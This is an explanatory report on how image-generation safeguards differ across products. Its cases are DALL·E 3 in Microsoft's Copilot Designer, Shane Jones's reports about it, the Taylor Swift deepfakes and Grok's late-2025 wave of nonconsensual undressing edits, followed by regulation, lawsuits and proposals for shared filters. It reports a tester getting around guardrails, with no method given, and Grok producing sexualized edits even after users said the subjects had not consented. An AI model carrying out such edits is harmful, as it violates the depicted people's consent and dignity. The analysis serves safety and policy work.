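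Leng and colleagues also tested a single output filter on the open model Bagel. On one set of prompts, a detector for sexual and other explicit images lowered the model's average unsafe score from 0.473 to 0.267, a 44% reduction. By comparison, OpenAI's image layer caught 87% of violating images in standard mode. The prompts and scoring differed, but an operator who adds only an off-the-shelf detector to an open model shouldn't expect the protection that OpenAI reports for its own monitor.

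## One image model behind different products

A company that builds a product on another company's image model gets whatever the model learned in training, but doesn't automatically get the refusals, rewriting rules and filters that the model's maker uses in its own products. The same model can therefore be safer in one product than in another.

OpenAI distinguished between the safeguards in its model and those in its products in a statement that GeekWire printed in January 2024. It said it had removed the most explicit images from DALL·E 3's training data and built classifiers that steered the model away from harmful images. It said it had added further safeguards to "our products, ChatGPT and the DALL-E API", such as declining requests that name public figures and filtering every image. The statement did not mention Microsoft's products.

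For DALL·E 3's training data, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent pictures that it had used for DALL·E 2, because those filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It added narrower filters for graphic sexual and hateful material. Early versions of DALL·E 3 could still draw nudity, so any product that used the model needed other safeguards too.

Even OpenAI's own two routes, the API and ChatGPT, differed. Its red-teamers tested both, and the company warned that results could differ between them, but its published examples all came from ChatGPT. Neither route was stricter in every respect. ChatGPT's chat model could refuse a request in light of the conversation, but the API's rewriter had the stricter rule on public figures, according to the instructions that Villa and colleagues extracted.

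### Shane Jones's warnings at Microsoft

Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 to developers through Azure, whose documentation lists one error message for a blocked prompt and another for a blocked picture. Microsoft also used the model in two consumer tools, Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing DALL·E 3 on his own initiative in late 2023 and found a way around some of its guardrails.

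Jones described what followed in letters to Microsoft's board, members of Congress and the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) writes that some of the most worrying pictures added harmful content to a harmless request. A two-word prompt about a car accident produced a picture of a woman kneeling in front of the car in her underwear, and several pictures of women in lingerie on or near a car.

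OpenAI had described this fault in its system card five months earlier and had reduced it to 0.7% of a set of difficult prompts by redrawing flagged pictures. Jones wrote that the version of DALL·E 3 in Copilot Designer still had the fault. Microsoft may have left out the redrawing step or set the classifier to flag fewer pictures.

Jones could also have seen the failures that remained after OpenAI's remedy. At a rate of 0.7%, about seven in 1,000 pictures would be bad. Jones sent the board more than 200 worrying pictures of all kinds, but the letters don't include the number of attempts. Still, several sexualized pictures from one short prompt would be surprising at that rate unless he had run the prompt hundreds of times.

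Jones considered DALL·E 3 the "core issue" but said that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems, according to O'Brien's (2024) Associated Press article, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. This is the most direct evidence that ChatGPT was safer than Copilot Designer, but it is one tester's judgment, without matched prompts or failure rates.

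Jones credited Copilot Designer's filters with catching most pictures full of blood and gun violence, but the tool readily drew teenagers with realistic assault rifles. A filter trained to recognize gore wouldn't be expected to flag a bloodless picture of a teenager holding a gun, so Microsoft needed a different rule as well as a more accurate filter.

### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members used Microsoft Designer to make pictures of celebrities. That made Designer a likely source, but Microsoft investigated and could not confirm it, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

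Microsoft's code of conduct already banned sexual pictures of people without their consent, so if the pictures did come from Designer, Microsoft failed to enforce its own rule. Whether or not they did, Microsoft strengthened its safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing 404 Media, reported that the changes included stronger filtering of text prompts.

Jones saw the episode as the kind of abuse he had warned about, but he did not say that anyone had used the method he found. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated his report and that his method did not get past their safety systems. Neither company published its test, and the letters don't describe the method. It may have stopped working before the companies tried it, or Jones and the companies may have disagreed about what counted as getting past a safeguard.

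Microsoft made more changes after Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission on March 6. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported them two days later, citing CNBC.

| Reported problem | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Sexual pictures of celebrities | Stronger filtering of text prompts, in January |
| Disturbing pictures from phrases such as "pro choice" | Blocks on those phrases, in March |
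| Children and teenagers with assault rifles | Refusals of such requests, in March |
| Violent car crashes | None by March 8; the pictures still appeared |

Blocking phrases is quick, but it also blocks innocent prompts. "Pro choice" names a political position, and an advocacy group might reasonably want a poster with those words. Microsoft would have had to ban a common subject to fix the car crash images this way. An output filter fits such cases better because the harm first appears in the picture. Neowin quoted a Microsoft statement saying that the company was continuing to adjust its filters and add controls.

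### Grok's image models

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also began with another company's image model. In August 2024, xAI added image generation to Grok on X, using FLUX.1 from the German company Black Forest Labs. Users soon made realistic pictures of politicians in invented scenes, which OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT did not allow at the time. Other services offered FLUX.1 too, so Grok's restrictions depended partly on what xAI chose to add. That December, xAI introduced its own image model, Aurora.

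A much more harmful episode began in late December 2025 on X, where users could ask Grok's account to edit photos that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress the person in the photo. The account replied publicly, so it published the edited images where the person's friends and colleagues might see them.

Independent counts agree that the scale was large, but they measure different things:

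- The research group AI Forensics studied pictures from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.
- A count quoted in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 in all.
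- Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Some people shown in minimal attire may have asked for a picture of themselves in swimwear, so the first two figures may include pictures made with consent. The third figure is an estimate because it relies on judging age from appearance. The main finding still holds, because even a small fraction of 160,000 pictures a day would be a serious failure.

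### The account, the website and the app

In early January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. At first the limit applied only to replies from Grok's X account, and people could still edit pictures without paying on Grok's separate website and app.

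By January 15, X had told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that it had stopped the account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal.

A rule based on the user's location leaves a gap. A user in a country with no such law may be allowed to edit a photo of a woman in London, and if the user posts it on X, her colleagues in London can still see it. To protect her, the rule would have to apply wherever the user was.

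Reports of problems continued on other routes. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This shows that the website failed to remove images, but it doesn't prove that the website would still make new ones.

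Reuters tested generation more directly and found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people after users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article does not specify which version of Grok Reuters used. The reports come from different months and cover different tests, so they can't show which route was safest by the end of the year.

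### Regulators and lawsuits

The law also treats the routes differently. The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, so Ofcom could investigate what the Grok account posted on X. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the web generally falls outside those rules, though a separate duty requires age checks if it can produce pornography.

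Making or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent has been a crime in the UK since February 6. A person who asks the app for such an image can therefore break the law even though Ofcom has no power over the service that makes it.

In the EU, the largest platforms have to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, although X had built it into the network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that all three variants of Grok are either part of X or closely related systems, so X should have assessed them. If the European Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave an image generator out of its assessment by treating it as a separate service.

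Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. The states argue that the companies avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Both accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's protections. Oregon also contends that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

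| Authority | Subject of the case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | X's handling of illegal content and complaints | Opened January 12; Ofcom moved to the decision stage in October |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Personal data and safeguards at X and xAI | Opened February 3; no reported outcome |
| European Commission | X's duties under the Digital Services Act | Opened January 26; still open |
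| Virginia and Oregon, US | Claims about safeguards and, in Oregon, the safeguards themselves | Filed November 23; unresolved |

Ofcom narrowed its case in October. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography on X, and X changed its systems to block this. Ofcom now monitors the age checks separately. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in the first week of December. But Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

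### A failure at the handoff or a permissive policy

These cases need different remedies, even though each ended with a picture that should not exist. The request for the car accident picture didn't include anything about people or clothing, so the woman in underwear resulted from a failure in turning the prompt into a picture.

The wave of edits on X is much harder to blame on the handoff. Users asked Grok in plain words to undress people in attached photos. The chat model had everything it needed to refuse, and a prompt filter could have caught the same words. In some requests, users admitted that the subject had not consented. The chat model might have left this out of its prompt to the image generator, but it would have read the admission before going ahead with the edit.

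The evidence points toward a choice by the provider. A group of 35 attorneys general, including Illinois's, objected that xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness as a selling point. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), the states' lawsuits allege that the company built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity. X also introduced restrictions within about two weeks of the first large wave, so the earlier lack of them was probably not due to a hard technical problem.

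However, a provider can allow nudity and still forbid it without consent, for example by allowing nude images of invented adults but not nude edits of real people. xAI may have wanted a policy like that and not put enough work into enforcing it. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If that is what happened, the cause was partly neglect, and a better-written policy would have changed little without people to enforce it.

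Because a policy and its enforcement can fail separately, an outside evaluator should report both whether the system followed its own rules and whether following them would have prevented the harm.

### When two companies share the work

Jones's attempts to report his findings show how, when a product involves two suppliers, neither may take responsibility for a problem. On December 1, 2023, he reported them through Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team replied the same day that the report did not affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested that he tell OpenAI, and closed the case. Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on December 9 and received no answer. He then published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft's lawyers had him delete.

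Microsoft later said that Jones should have used its internal channels, and that it had sent him to OpenAI because the report concerned an OpenAI product. It added that a senior product leader had passed his findings on. Jones also complained that one of those channels, the Office of Responsible AI, took reports through an email address that reached five people and gave no tracking numbers. He wrote that a leader of Copilot Designer had told him the office did not forward reports about the product.

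A fairer division would assign each fault to the company that can fix it. Only OpenAI could retrain DALL·E 3 to stop sexualizing women in ordinary scenes. Microsoft controlled Copilot Designer's filters and chose to promote the tool as suitable for everyone, so it was responsible for releasing it despite knowing about the fault. Jones asked Microsoft to add warnings and raise the Android app's age rating to 17 and over, which it could have done without OpenAI's help.

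Both companies also need to share what they learn. A supplier that discovers a new weakness should tell its partners which safeguard deals with it. A partner that receives a report should send it directly to the supplier rather than leave an employee to submit it through a public web form. The contract could require a named contact and a deadline for fixes.

With Grok in 2026, one group of companies controlled the chat model, the image model and the social network, so nobody could blame an outside supplier. xAI instead sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Someone who does this is clearly responsible for it, but that doesn't excuse the company if ordinary safeguards would have blocked his requests.

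### The same safeguards on every route

One proposal is to run the same safeguards wherever an image model is available. The reason is that people who want a forbidden picture can choose their route. Suppose a model is available through three products, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of forbidden requests that each lets through. If the values are 5%, 5% and 50%, and people use the products equally, the average is 20%. But if everyone moves to the weakest product, half the requests succeed. If they try each product once, and the products fail independently, the share who get the picture is:

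1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 55%

Improving the first two products from 5% to 1% would lower this only to 51%, while improving the third to 5% would lower it to about 14%.

The safeguards can't be identical in every product, because an API that takes a single prompt has no conversation for a chat model to consider. An output filter is easier to share. The company that hosts the image model could attach the filter to it, so that every picture is checked, whichever product it was made through. OpenAI said in 2024 that it filtered all pictures from both ChatGPT and its API. But any kind of picture the shared filter missed would get through in every product, so partners would still have reason to add their own checks.

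Some protections depend on the platform where people share pictures. The attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users decide whether Grok can edit their posts, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Only X could offer that setting, since an image model has no information about who posted a photo. The setting would also give people some control over photos of themselves before anyone edits them, at least when they posted the photos.

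Common safeguards also can't reach operators who run an open model themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated pictures online at the time, while others appeared on pages that advertised tools for making them or in leftover search results. Because much of this harm involves small, often offshore sites, the researchers want to require app stores, payment firms and web hosts to check whom they serve.

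### Letting business customers adjust the filters

Applying the strictest filter to every product would block a good deal of legitimate work. During the early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found nudity in a medical context among the pictures that broke its policy. A publisher of nursing textbooks could need such pictures, and a museum might need realistic scenes of war. Both would turn to a less careful supplier if they were held to a fixed filter designed for the general public.

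Other customers need more protection than the default provides. A drawing app for eight-year-olds should probably block pictures of weapons and alcohol that an advertising agency can use freely. Google lets developers choose how strictly Imagen filters pictures, but a developer who picks a loose setting may be applying it to users Google doesn't know.

A supplier could deal with this by applying some rules to every customer and making others adjustable. It would always block sexual images of children and sexual edits of real people made without their consent. A verified textbook publisher could relax the filter for medical nudity, and the supplier could check a sample of the publisher's images and withdraw the setting if they weren't medical. The supplier would need to tie the permission to that publisher's account and stated use, so that a public chatbot couldn't use a setting meant for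 a nursing textbook.
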